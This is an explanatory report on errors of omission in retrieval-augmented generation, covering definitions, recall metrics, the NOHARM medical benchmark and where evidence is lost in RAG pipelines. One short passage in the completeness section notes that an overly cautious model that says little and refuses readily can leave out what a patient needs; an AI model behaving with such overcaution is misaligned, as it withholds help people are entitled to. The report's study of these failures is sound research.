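# Errors of omission in retrieval-augmented generation and how to audit them

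## What is an error of omission in retrieval-augmented generation?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents and a language model then answers a question from what the search returned. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the term in 2020. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that such systems are usually built because a model's knowledge stops growing when its training ends and never included a client's files or yesterday's news. Web search has moved the same way. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagen, Mothe and colleagues), the report of a 2025 research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, describes how a generated text with references has replaced the list of "ten blue links". Readers who once saw at least the titles of documents that disagreed with one another now see only what went into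 the generated text.

A retrieval-augmented answer contains an error of omission if it leaves out decisive evidence that was available or should have been. Evidence is decisive if including it would change the conclusion, its strength, or the action a competent reader would take.

### How a question becomes a cited answer

Before anyone asks a question, someone assembles a collection of documents, such as a hospital's guidelines or a firm's contracts. Software then cuts each document into passages, because whole documents are too long to search and compare well. The simplest method cuts after a fixed number of words, with a little overlap between passages. This is fast, but as Tang and colleagues point out, it splits text mid-thought. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends cutting at sentence or section boundaries and storing headings, dates and authorship alongside the text.

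The passages then go into a sparse index, a dense index or, in many systems, both. A sparse index matches exact words, which suits names, identifiers and numbers. A dense index uses an embedding model to turn each passage into a vector (a long list of numbers). Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors, so dense search can find a passage that shares no words with the question.

When a question arrives, the system may rewrite it or split it into simpler ones. The result is the query. In dense search the same embedding model turns the query into a vector $q$, and the retriever compares it with the vector $p$ of each passage, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

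$$\text{similarity}(q,p)=\frac{q\cdot p}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}$$

The closer the two vectors are in direction, the higher the passage ranks. Often a second, slower model then reranks the best candidates, reading each one together with the question. Only the k highest-ranked passages, called the top-k, go any further. Kim et al. (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, call this selection "the primary decision-making component" of a RAG system.

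The top-k passages make up the context, which is given to a language model along with the question and some instructions. This model, called the generator, writes the answer from the context. The instructions usually tell it to use only information from the passages and to cite a passage for each claim.

*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers' baseline pipeline narrowed its material at each stage. TREC is an evaluation series run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Two retrievers, one sparse and one dense, each fetched 1,000 results per query from a large web collection. The organisers merged the two lists, reranked the results and kept 100 passages. The generator then wrote an answer of at most 400 words, with citations for each sentence. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and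 colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, built a smaller system for questions about scientific papers. It passed only 60 sentences to the generator, because the model could take in only about 8,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time.

In newer "agentic" systems, the model determines at run time whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. The stages are the same but not scheduled in advance, and the system can also miss evidence by ending its search too early. Every stage discards material, and any of them can discard decisive evidence.

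### Omission, fabrication, abstention and brevity

The terms "commission" and "omission" have a long history in patient safety. PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, defines an error of commission as doing something wrong and an error of omission as failing to do the right thing. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from doctors' real requests for specialist advice, applies these terms to AI systems, which make errors of commission by recommending inappropriate actions and errors of omission by leaving out appropriate ones.

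Researchers who study generated medical text use a narrower definition. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) defines a clinically significant omission as a finding, medication, allergy, red flag or similar item that is in the consultation transcript, matters to the patient's care, and is missing from the note. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* defines omission in hospital discharge instructions similarly, but uses a reference text instead of a transcript. Both definitions compare the output with one fixed text, which a RAG answer doesn't have. A RAG answer could be compared with the passages in its context, the whole collection, or the literature that the collection should have held. A trial is missing for the patient whether the retriever never fetched it or the generator skipped it, which is why the definition above includes the words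 "available or should have been". An answer can therefore summarize its context faultlessly and still contain an error of omission.

Fabrication is instead an error of commission, in which the answer contains something that no source supports. Martin-Boyle and colleagues separate the two by rating answers both as correct or incorrect and as complete or incomplete. Their judges were scientists and engineers who asked questions about papers they had written themselves. One asked how a team had characterised the performance of its microphones before deployment. The system correctly named the four kinds of measurement but left out the frequency and sound pressure used for calibration, the equipment, and the test conditions for the noise floor. The experts held that the answer would mislead without these details, yet a check for false sentences would have passed it. A similar legal case appears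 in *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test of language models on judicial work. One summary correctly reports that a contract was void because the plaintiff lacked decision-making capacity, but omits the lower court's reasoning and the Supreme Court's rebuttal of it. In the expert annotation, this is a retention failure and not a hallucination. The model under test, Qwen3.5-9B, accepted the summary.

The two faults can also occur together, with the omission causing the other. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, asked a system which of two defendants had received the longer sentence. The retriever found the passage showing that one of them got eight years, but the reranker placed it below the cut-off. The system answered that the other defendant had the longer sentence, at four years, and added that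 the context did not mention the first defendant's sentence.

Abstention means declining to answer or stating that the evidence is insufficient. It can be a mistake, as when one of the systems above reported that a paper did not explicitly state the type of microphone architecture, even though the paper's whole purpose was to explain that architecture. But an abstention, unlike an omission, shows the reader where the gap is, so they can look elsewhere. The experts in Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study worried that if a system ignored an important section, someone who had not read the paper closely would have no way of knowing.

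Brevity is harder to separate from omission because every answer leaves out nearly everything. *Large Language Models as Information Sources* (2025) describes a critical omission as a failure to include what is necessary for "a full understanding" of a situation, decision or recommendation. Read strictly, that definition would find a critical omission in almost any short answer. Evaluators of search systems have a more workable scheme, in which they break a good answer into single facts, known as nuggets, and grade each one. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) traces the practice to the TREC question-answering track of 2003. A "vital" nugget must appear for the response to be good, while an "okay" nugget is worth having but dispensable, so leaving one out counts as brevity rather than an error of omission. Readers do want brevity. In Martin-Boyle and colleagues' validation study, eight of the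 ten scientists complained, unprompted, that answers were too wordy, the same number that complained of a missed main point.

### The test of decisiveness

This report sorts facts into vital and okay by imagining the missing item added to the answer, with nothing else changed except what follows from it. The item was decisive if a competent reader would then reach a different conclusion, hold the same conclusion with different confidence, or act differently.

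Li, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Is Not Telling*, tested something close to this with customer-service agents. In one dialogue, a customer wants to cancel a garden hose from a larger order, but the shop's system can cancel only whole orders. The customer keeps the order if the agent mentions this constraint, but confirms the cancellation if the agent leaves it out. The researchers then took failed dialogues and inserted the missing information at the customer's last decision before the agent changed anything in the database. The agent's first change to the database was correct more often than when they inserted only extra words or the agent's private reasoning. The customer in the garden-hose dialogues was a language model, and customer service is quite different from medical evidence, so the result supports the method more than any particular rate.

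American securities law has needed a similar test for half a century, because companies can mislead investors by leaving facts out. In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the lower court had counted as material every fact that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The U.S. Supreme Court raised the standard, requiring a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have seen the fact as significantly altering the "total mix" of information. The law firm Bracewell's *Materiality in Review* (2024) quotes the Court's reason: managers afraid of liability would otherwise bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". The same reasoning justifies brevity in generated answers, so any audit of omissions should also require "would" rather than "might". The legal standard is still looser than asking whether a fact would change the reader's decision,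 since a fact can alter the total mix without changing what the investor decides. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Securities Misrepresentations or Omissions Materiality*, tells jurors to judge materiality by the circumstances at the time of the statement. By the same logic, an audit shouldn't count a clinical trial as omitted if it was published the week after the answer.

### An invented example: does this drug suit me?

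The following case is invented, drug and studies included. A patient asks a RAG system whether a certain drug suits them. Experts have fixed in advance the required facts, meaning the single checkable statements that a complete answer must contain:

1. A trial showed that the drug has a benefit.
2. The drug has a standard dose.
3. A later trial found no benefit.
4. The drug carries a warning about liver damage.
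5. A guideline makes the drug a second choice, after another treatment.

The system answers in four sentences, two describing the benefit in the first trial and two explaining the dose. A retrieved passage supports each sentence.

The contrary study is the easiest of the missing items to test. Adding the later trial to the answer changes the conclusion from "the drug works" to "the trials disagree", or to something less favorable if the later trial was larger and better. But a contrary trial that was too small to detect the benefit would barely change a competent reader's conclusion. An answer that reported only the negative trial would also fail the test.

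The liver warning does not contradict the claim that the drug helps, but it can change what a patient does. A patient with liver disease might have to avoid the drug, and one who is unsure might ask for a blood test first. The system has no information about this patient's liver, so its answer has to include the warning. A patient may reasonably act on a serious signal before the science is settled. The Supreme Court took a similar view of investors in *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), where a drug manufacturer argued that reports of side effects matter to investors only if they show a statistically significant increase in risk. The Court rejected that requirement, according to the law firm Proskauer. The answer can leave out a mild and rare side effect that nobody would act on.

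The guideline compares the drug with the alternatives, which the patient's question did not mention, and may contain no new measurements. Every sentence of the answer remains true when the guideline is added, but the sensible next step becomes a conversation about the other treatment. If the guideline had simply endorsed the drug for patients like this one, leaving it out would usually have been harmless.

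Missing items can also change an answer only when combined, as with two faint safety signals of the same kind, so an auditor has to test them together as well as individually.

All of this depends on the judgement of a "competent reader", and competent readers differ. Wu and colleagues measured this disagreement by having board-certified doctors rate 4,249 possible actions for how far benefit outweighed harm, 12,747 ratings in all. For clearly appropriate or clearly inappropriate actions, the ratings were within two points of each other 95.5% of the time. Specialists can evidently agree on much of what an answer must not leave out, although two points is a generous tolerance and the disagreements would be over actions in the middle of the scale.

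### Precision, recall and F1

Two ratios from information retrieval turn the distinction between commission and omission into numbers. Let TP (true positives) be the number of items that a system included and should have, FP (false positives) the number it included and should not have, and FN (false negatives) the number it should have included and did not. Then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}\qquad\text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

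Errors of commission raise FP and lower precision. Errors of omission raise FN and lower recall. F1 combines the two ratios as their harmonic mean:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Suppose a system recommends ten actions to a doctor. Nine are appropriate, but specialists would have wanted thirty. Precision is 9/10, or 0.9, and recall is 9/30, or 0.3. Their ordinary average looks respectable at 0.6. F1 is only 0.45 because it is a harmonic mean, which stays closer to the lower number.

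Recall and precision are each easy to raise alone. A system that pasted its entire collection into every answer would have excellent recall but very low precision. Precision would be perfect if the system made only one safe recommendation. A system that recommended nothing would make no errors of commission, but its recall would be zero and its precision would be undefined (0/0). Wu and colleagues therefore include a hypothetical "do nothing" adviser in their benchmark to measure the harm of inaction.

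For written answers, precision and recall usually count different things. Groundedness, also called faithfulness, is a form of precision. It is the share of the answer's claims that the supplied sources support. Coverage is a form of recall. It is the share of required facts that the answer states, and someone must list those facts independently of the answer. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) measures completeness this way, as the proportion of "must-have statements" that a response explicitly covers. A single sentence may state two required facts or none, so the number of supported claims need not match the number of required facts stated.

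Plain recall also weights every required fact equally, so a missing dose lowers the score as much as a missing liver warning. Wu and colleagues weight each error by the severity of the harm it could do. This brings the score closer to what a patient would care about, but requires the experts to make one more judgement per item.

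## How often do answers leave out what matters, and with what harm?

Researchers have no single rate for how often retrieval-augmented answers leave out decisive evidence, because they have counted different things: missing actions, missing facts, faulty summaries and complaints. The best counts come from medical studies. In the largest of these, the NOHARM benchmark, Wu and colleagues found that advice from AI systems had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. They classed more than 80% of the severe errors as omissions. Smaller studies also found answers and summaries that were accurate but left out something important.

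### How NOHARM counts omissions

The cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, which specialists answer from the medical record. For the December 2025 version of the study, Wu and colleagues narrowed 16,399 consultations to 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties. They included a case only if every specialist who reviewed it approved it.

The answer key lists possible actions for each case. The researchers asked eight language models for good and bad recommendations, received 17,278, and merged the duplicates into 4,249 actions, about 42 per case. Three doctors independently rated each action on a nine-point scale that combined the RAND/UCLA method of weighing benefit against harm with the World Health Organization's definitions of harm severity. For a simple urinary tract infection, the appropriate actions include a urine test, a first-line antibiotic and advice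 on when to come back, and the inappropriate ones include opioids for the pain. An error counted as severe only if all three doctors agreed, which kept the severe count low. The key may lack useful actions that none of the eight models proposed, and no system could lose marks for omitting those.

The July 2026 revision added 1,000 variants of the cases, in which doctors changed details that should not affect the recommendations. The researchers tested 45 language models and four clinical RAG tools on the benchmark, and based their main results on 20 of the models and all four tools. The "do nothing" adviser could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases.

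Doing nothing can fail only by omission, so the 37% figure means that about 37% of cases contained an action whose absence could do severe harm. A severe omission was possible only in those cases. The best system made a severe error of some kind in 2.9% of all cases, so it left out something critical in at most about 8% of the cases where that could happen (2.9 divided by 37). The same calculation gives an upper limit of 66% for the worst system.

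No patient received the advice, and the percentages reflect the harm experts think could follow if someone applied it directly. The questions describe difficult outpatient cases, mostly of low urgency, so the rates may not hold on a hospital ward or for routine visits.

### How the clinical tools did

The four clinical RAG tools had the lowest error rates, and their performance fell less than that of the general models when the case details changed. Retrieval may not be the reason, because the tools also differ in their instructions and engineering, and nobody tested them with retrieval switched off.

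Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences among the four tools, but two vendors each claimed to have won. Mullie (2026), in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study*, ranked Doximity first, while AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) ranked AMBOSS first, ahead of Doximity. Neither ranking gives a hospital much help in choosing between the two products.

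OpenEvidence, a third vendor, disputed Doximity's score. Its chief executive, Daniel Nadler, objected that a rigorous study would not let "AIs with perfect memories" ask for re-tests, as Lazarus (2026) reported in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw*. Wu and colleagues disclose that the maker of one product asked to repeat a smaller test, done by hand on about a tenth of the benchmark, saying it had been in the middle of an update. They published both results. To check whether memorising cases could inflate a score, they also trained two models on the public cases. Both models then did almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones, and no tested system showed this pattern. The check would not catch a system that had stored the private cases during an earlier run, so Nadler's objection has some force.

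The main results could be somewhat better than what a doctor typing into the product would get. Every product the researchers tested both by hand and through its programming interface scored lower by hand, though the tests were run on different dates, so updates may explain the gap.

### What the 80% figure means

The most quoted result from NOHARM is the share of severe errors that are omissions. It is easy to misread because omissions also make up most of the severe errors when actions are chosen at random. As a control in the December version, the researchers simulated an adviser that picked actions at random from each case's list, as many as the language models typically recommended for that case. Omissions made up 63.9% of its severe errors, compared with 76.6% for the language models.

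A random adviser omits a lot because it picks only some of about 42 actions, not because it tends to leave out good advice in particular. Most of the models' 76.6% could therefore come from the test's design. The models made about 3.3 severe omissions for every severe commission, against 1.8 for random choice, which is a real difference but much smaller than the 76.6% suggests.

Even the difference in share doesn't necessarily mean that the models omitted more. Suppose the random adviser makes 64 severe omissions and 36 severe commissions. A better adviser halves the omissions to 32 and cuts the commissions to 10. Omissions now make up 76% of its severe errors, up from 64%. The share rises whenever a system gets better at avoiding harmful suggestions faster than it gets better at including necessary ones, and it is 100% for the adviser who does nothing.

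In practice, the headline still means that most of the severe errors left to fix are omissions. In the December version, the top models did better than the others largely because they made fewer severe omissions of diagnostic tests and counselling. The July revision adds that recall was worse than precision for nearly all models. However, precision there covers only recommendations that match an action on the list, so an unforeseen harmful suggestion would not lower it.

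The control comes from the December version, and the revision changed the models, the cases and the scoring, so subtracting 63.9% from the newer "more than 80%" would mix two different tests. In July, Lazarus gave 76.6% as the share of all harmful errors, but it was the December version's share of severe ones.

NOHARM counts omitted actions, not omitted documents. A tool can retrieve the right guideline and fail to recommend what is in it, or recommend the right test without having retrieved anything on the subject. An answer can also list every appropriate action but leave out a trial that casts doubt on one of them. Auditors can find out whether documents were missing only by examining the system itself, as *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* does stage by stage.

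### Completeness and restraint

If systems leave out too much, an obvious remedy is to make them recommend more. The December version tested how well this works, using three scores. Completeness was the share of cases in which a system made every highly appropriate recommendation, meaning every one whose omission would cause at least moderate harm. Restraint was the share of its recommendations that were appropriate and not merely of uncertain value. Safety combined harmful errors of both kinds. For case $i$, with $c_{i,h}$ errors at severity level $h$ and a weight $w_h$ for each level,

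$$\text{safety}_i=1-\frac{\min\left(w_{\text{severe}},\ \sum_h w_h\,c_{i,h}\right)}{w_{\text{severe}}}$$

In the main analysis, a mild error has a weight of 1, a moderate error 5 and a severe error 25, so one severe error or five moderate ones reduce a case's score to zero.

Across 176 systems, each a single model or a team of models, completeness and restraint had a correlation of −0.69. Systems that covered more of the necessary actions also tended to add more doubtful ones. The correlation accounts for a little under half of the variation, and the 176 points are not independent because many of the teams share models.

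Safety was highest at moderate restraint and fell with either more or less. Wu and colleagues confirmed this by changing the instructions. Encouraging the models to recommend more made GPT-5, which had been very restrained, safer, but made Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already gave advice liberally, less safe. In the July revision, prompts that encouraged completeness helped the general models but made the clinical RAG tools worse. An instruction to be thorough can therefore reduce omissions in one product and do harm in another, so a developer has to test its effect on each product.

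These results also suggest that a cautious model, one that says little and refuses readily, can be unsafe in medicine because it may leave out something the patient needs. Developers often treat such a model as the safe choice.

### Omissions by the reader

A complete answer helps only if the reader uses it. For the July revision, Wu and colleagues ran a randomized study with 101 generalist physicians in the United States. Each physician wrote management plans for six cases: two with conventional resources and no AI, two with GPT-5.4 available in a chat window, and two with any resource they liked, including AI.

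Physicians did better in both conditions that allowed AI. The gap was larger between those who used it and those who did not, but this comparison is weaker evidence because the physicians chose whether to use it. Even with AI, they scored below many of the AI systems working alone.

Across 222 cases in which a physician exchanged messages with GPT-5.4, the model frequently suggested appropriate actions that the physician left out of the plan. Physicians also thought of appropriate actions that the model had missed. A plan combining the physician's actions with all of the model's would have scored higher than either one's plan alone.

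It is unclear from the scores why physicians dropped these suggestions. Some may have overlooked them, some may have disagreed, and some may have kept their plans short. Physicians sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and those who sent more did no better. The omission rate of decisions made with a tool can differ from that of the tool's answers. It could be higher if readers skip advice, or lower if they already know what the answers left out.

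### Accurate answers with critical gaps

NOHARM's questions come from doctors, but a small comparison using patients' questions shows how much accuracy and completeness can differ. In *Reliability and readability of five large language models in answering patient-oriented questions*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) took 15 questions from popular Google searches about rectal prolapse, in which the rectum slips out of place. They put each question once to ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity and DeepSeek through the free websites. Two colorectal specialists, who did not know which system wrote each answer, compared the 75 answers with checklists drawn from clinical guidelines.

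They rated 69 of the answers (92%) fully accurate and found no harmful recommendation in any of them. Ten of the 15 questions called for safety information that the researchers had specified in advance, and six of the 50 answers to those questions (12%) had a critical omission. The missing information concerned the warning signs of a trapped prolapse that is losing its blood supply, which is an emergency, as well as the limits of treatment without surgery, the difference between emergency and planned operations, and the risks of surgical mesh.

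DeepSeek made five of the six critical omissions and Gemini made one. Each system answered only ten eligible questions, once each, which is too little data to rank them, and no pairwise difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The other scores barely reflected these omissions. DeepSeek's median checklist coverage was 90%, the same as Gemini's and slightly below the 91.7% of ChatGPT, which had no critical omissions. All five systems had a median of 4 on a five-point scale of overall quality. An average over required facts and a specialist's overall impression can therefore both be favorable even when an answer omits the fact that would have sent a patient to hospital.

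The study does not isolate retrieval. Perplexity ran in search mode, but the websites did not disclose everything the systems did before answering, so the 12% rate describes consumer chatbots rather than RAG specifically.

### Summaries of patient records

Omissions are easier to identify in summaries of medical records, because the source material is known and the reader can check it. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) collected comments from ten physicians who tested a tool for summarizing patients' notes. The physicians assessed 208 summaries and wrote comments on 147 of them. The researchers sorted the comments by theme and found 46 remarks about missing information and five about invented or wrong information. One summary left out that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant,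 although a note given to the tool mentioned it.

The physicians wrote down whatever struck them, nobody searched each record for gaps, and the researchers could assign several codes to one comment, so we cannot conclude that 46 of 147 summaries, or 31%, had an omission. The tool also ran on the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and could handle only 8,192 tokens, so sometimes most of a patient's notes never reached the model. Another 27 comments concerned such limits, which a current model would largely remove. It might still make omissions like the missing transplant assessment, where the note did reach the model.

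The ratio of 46 to 5 is still informative, particularly because readers notice an invented fact more easily than a missing one. Some physicians rated a summary positively but described a fault in their written comment, so thumbs-up ratings alone would not have revealed those faults.

Kahl and colleagues also cite two earlier rates that look irreconcilable. Williams and colleagues found that 47% of 100 emergency department summaries left out clinically relevant information. Asgari and colleagues, working with 450 clinical notes, reported an omission rate of 3.45% and a hallucination rate of 1.47%. The tools and tasks differed, but the unit of counting alone can produce a gap of this size. Imagine a summarizer that drops each relevant fact with a probability of 3.45%, independently of the others. If a record contains 18 such facts, the chance that at least one is missing is

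$$1-(1-0.0345)^{18}\approx 0.47$$

So a tool could omit 3.45% of facts overall and still leave 47% of its summaries missing at least one. Anyone quoting an omission rate should state whether it is per fact or per answer, and how many facts an answer was supposed to contain.

### Do specialised clinical tools leave out less?

NOHARM favours the specialised tools. Two other comparisons from 2026 disagree with each other, and neither provides an omission rate.

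In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers to 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. The answers came from OpenEvidence, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, with the names hidden, and the physicians judged questions in their own specialties. The physicians preferred OpenEvidence on all five criteria, including completeness. Its wins exceeded its losses by 25 to 39 percentage points, depending on the criterion.

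This preference is weak evidence about completeness. Physicians tended to rate the longer answer as more complete, regardless of which system wrote it, and GPT-5.5, which came last, wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its pairs. The physicians had no list of required facts, and half of the ratings took about two minutes or less. If both answers left out the same warning, the comparison would not reveal it. OpenEvidence also supplied the questions and ran the survey, though the authors were independent of the company and the analysis was blinded. Of the 12,000 physicians invited, 1.2% completed the evaluation.

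Vishwanath and colleagues reported the opposite result in *Nature Medicine*, with general-purpose models outperforming specialised tools, including OpenEvidence, on several clinical criteria. Feng and colleagues suggest that the choice of questions and the grading method may explain the difference. The questions in the *Nature Medicine* study came from an organisation's ChatGPT system, and doctors may ask ChatGPT different things than they ask OpenEvidence. Twelve physicians from one institution graded the answers, scoring each one separately on a four-point scale. Each type of tool did better on questions from its own users, so the source of the questions may have affected the results. A buyer would learn more from a test that uses questions from their own clinic and marks the answers against a list of required facts.

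### Outside medicine

None of these rates can be used as an estimate for law, scientific literature search or general web search, where expert-made answer keys are scarcer. The court summary from *TriBench-Ko* is a single example, and the tally of complaints in Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study counts dissatisfied scientists rather than faulty answers.

A useful rate for a legal research tool would be the share of questions on which it failed to report contrary authority, such as a later ruling that overturns the case it cites. Lawyers would first have to agree on which authorities a competent answer to each question must mention. General AI search is harder to measure because users can ask about anything. Counting one-sided answers would be informative only for questions on which experts had already identified opposing evidence strong enough to change a reader's mind, since a one-sided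 answer is correct when the evidence points one way.

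## At which stage is the evidence lost?

A developer can't tell what to repair from a count of omissions in finished answers. If the liver warning in the invented example never entered the collection, no retriever can find it, and if the generator skipped the warning when it was in its context, a larger collection won't help. In most studies that have examined the stages of the pipeline, more evidence was lost before the generator started writing than afterwards. The proportions vary between systems, though, and the generator's share of the failures grows as retrieval improves.

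### Four stages and a second route

A fact from the documents has to survive four stages. It must be in the collection (with probability $c$), the retriever must find it ($f$), its passage must stay in the top-k ($t$), and the generator must use it ($u$). Each probability applies only to facts that survived the stage before, so

$$P(\text{stated from the documents})=c\,f\,t\,u$$

If all four probabilities are 90%, the fact reaches the output only 66% of the time. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a test of AI research agents, estimates the last probability by checking the retrieved material and the finished report against the same list of facts. Retention is the share of the listed facts found in the retrieved material that also appear in the report.

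The product is not the probability that the answer contains the fact, because the generator learned a great deal in training and can state things that no passage supplied. Let $s=cft$ be the probability that the fact reaches the context, and $m$ the probability that the model supplies it from memory when it does not. Then

$$P(\text{stated})=s\,u+(1-s)\,m$$

With the same 90% stages and an $m$ of 50%, the fact appears in 79% of answers instead of 66%.

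$m$ depends on the fact and on how the model works. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro store 95–98% of the facts tested, but fail to recall 26–34% of them when they answer directly. Reasoning before answering reduces the failures to 11–12%.

Retrieval can also lower $m$, so a bad set of passages can be worse than none. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) describes "parametric memory suppression", in which a model answers a question correctly without documents but wrongly with them.

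*IRB* (2026) sorts questions by whether memory and retrieval each succeed, and calls the cases where both fail "hopeless". Decisive evidence can easily fall into this group. For example, a safety warning issued last month is in no model's training data, so if the retriever misses it, nothing else in the pipeline can supply it. Even when memory supplies a fact that the retriever missed, the reader has no source to check.

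### Names for the failures

Leung and colleagues built a typical RAG system, tested it on documents from finance, law and medicine, and sorted the errors they saw into 16 types. Five of these describe ways to lose evidence:

| Stage | Error type | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting into passages | Overchunking | A cut separates a fact from the text around it |
| Cutting into passages | Context mismatch | A passage loses the words that would have identified its subject |
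| Retrieval | Missed retrieval | The retriever does not return the relevant passage |
| Reranking | Low recall | The retriever finds the passage, but the reranker puts it below the cut-off |
| Generation | Incomplete answer | The answer is correct and comes from the documents, but lacks critical details |

The taxonomy has no name for a fact that the collection never held, because Leung and colleagues left out faults in the collection itself.

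One of their examples shows how an early fault can look like a later one. Someone asks why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. One passage names the Philippines and attributes its natural disasters to its location. The next explains that "the country" faces the Pacific, where 60% of the world's typhoons form. The retriever ranked that second passage low because it never names the Philippines, and the answer gave only "geographical location, climate, and topography". The fault lies in where the software cut the text, though a developer might blame the retriever.

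The researchers examined 377 wrong answers by hand and assigned each to the earliest stage that had gone wrong. They attributed 20% to chunking, 43% to retrieval, 12% to reranking and 25% to generation. Counting only the earliest error raises the share for early stages, since a generation error isn't counted when an earlier stage also failed. The sample also covers every kind of wrong answer, including fabrications, so these percentages are not shares of omissions.

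Automatic diagnosis is still unreliable. The researchers' classifier chose the same stage as the human annotators only 57.8% of the time, and it attributed errors to the generator more often than they did. An audit that traces individual losses will need people to check at least some of them.

Leung and colleagues then improved the early stages by splitting documents at sentence boundaries and passing more passages to the generator. Wrong answers to the English questions fell from 832 to 534. The classifier counted about as many generation errors as before (288, up from 272), so their share of the total rose from a third to more than half. *Legal RAG Bench* (2026) describes the same shift in legal question answering. The choice of embedding model affected accuracy most, and with the best model, a larger share of the remaining errors came from the generator.

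### What eighteen medical experts found

Hyunjae Kim and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed stage-by-stage count in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*. They put 200 questions to GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, each with and without retrieval. Half came from patients on an online consultation platform, and half were modelled on the US medical licensing examination. The answer key contained 1,925 must-have statements. Medical annotators had already marked the statements for the patients' questions, and GPT-4o extracted the ones for the examination questions from experts' explanations.

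Eighteen medical experts made 80,502 judgements:

- 30,800 on whether a retrieved passage supported a must-have statement
- 26,032 on whether a reference in an answer matched a retrieved passage
- 15,970 on whether a statement in an answer was true
- 7,700 on whether an answer contained a must-have statement

The retriever searched PubMed, Wikipedia, textbooks, clinical guidelines and a medical reference work, and returned 16 passages per question. Together, those passages supported only 33% of the must-have statements, with 40% for patients' questions and 26% for the longer examination questions. For 31% of the questions, none of the passages was relevant.

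The generators then left out much of the relevant evidence they received. GPT-4o cited 49% of the relevant passages it was given, and Llama cited 28%. Both cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones.

If the answers had depended on the passages alone, they could have covered at most a third of the must-have statements. GPT-4o's answers covered more than 60% and Llama's nearly half, so memory must have supplied much of the content. The researchers compared each model with and without retrieval on the same statements, grouped by what had happened to the evidence:

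| Must-have statements | GPT-4o without retrieval | GPT-4o with retrieval | Llama without retrieval | Llama with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by a passage that the answer cited | 68.2% | 71.7% | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Supported by a passage that the answer did not cite | 65.3% | 60.6% | 57.2% | 56.0% |
| Supported by no passage | 64.2% | 62.1% | 51.3% | 44.8% |

The bottom row gives estimates of $m$. GPT-4o stated 62.1% of the facts that retrieval had missed entirely. Llama stated 44.8%, which is 6.5 points lower than when it had no passages. For one question, whether poison ivy is contagious, the retriever returned passages about the comic-book villain Poison Ivy, and Llama wrote about her.

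The favorable result for retrieval in the top row partly reflects how the researchers formed the groups. A model that states a fact is more likely to cite the passage behind it, so the cited group contains more successes and the uncited group, in the middle row, contains fewer. Even so, both models stated more than half of the facts whose passages they had not cited, so a missing citation doesn't mean a missing fact. The 49% and 28% are therefore citation rates and can't stand in for $u$.

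References that the models supplied from memory were harder to verify. About 10% of GPT-4o's references and 38% of Llama's matched none of the retrieved passages. The researchers could not confirm the existence of 77% of these unmatched Llama references.

Overall, retrieval made the answers slightly less complete, lowering the share of must-have statements they covered by 0.4 percentage points for GPT-4o and 5.4 for Llama. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones are much better at ignoring irrelevant text. The 33% figure, however, measures the retriever, so it would be the same with any generator.

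### Filtering passages and rewriting queries

The same researchers tried two repairs. The first was a small language model, trained on the experts' relevance labels, that filtered out irrelevant passages. The second was query rewriting, in which the model drafts an answer and then uses the draft as its search query.

The two repairs were tested, separately and together, on five sets of multiple-choice medical questions. Compared with no retrieval, the two together raised Llama's accuracy by up to 12 percentage points on one set and 8.2 on another. GPT-4o gained 3.4 and 6.6 points on the same two sets and nothing on the other three, where its scores were already high. Either repair alone gave less consistent results.

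Better exam scores do not show that written answers leave out less, and the researchers did not repeat the completeness test with the repairs in place. The filter can also lose evidence. It kept only 66% of the passages that the experts had marked relevant, and GPT-4o, used as a filter without special training, kept 32%. Anyone adding a filter to prevent omissions should check what it discards, because accuracy can rise even when the filter removes a rare warning.

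Query rewriting raised the share of relevant passages among 256 results from 13% to 32%, as judged by the filter rather than the experts. A draft answer can add medical vocabulary that the patient's question lacked, but if the draft leaves out the liver warning, the query may leave it out too.

### Newer models

*VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu et al., 2026) tested nine models on questions about real PDFs, including financial reports, research papers and manuals. People had marked the pages that held each answer. Every model answered once with the marked pages and once with a retriever's three top-ranked pages, so the difference in accuracy shows how much was lost to imperfect retrieval.

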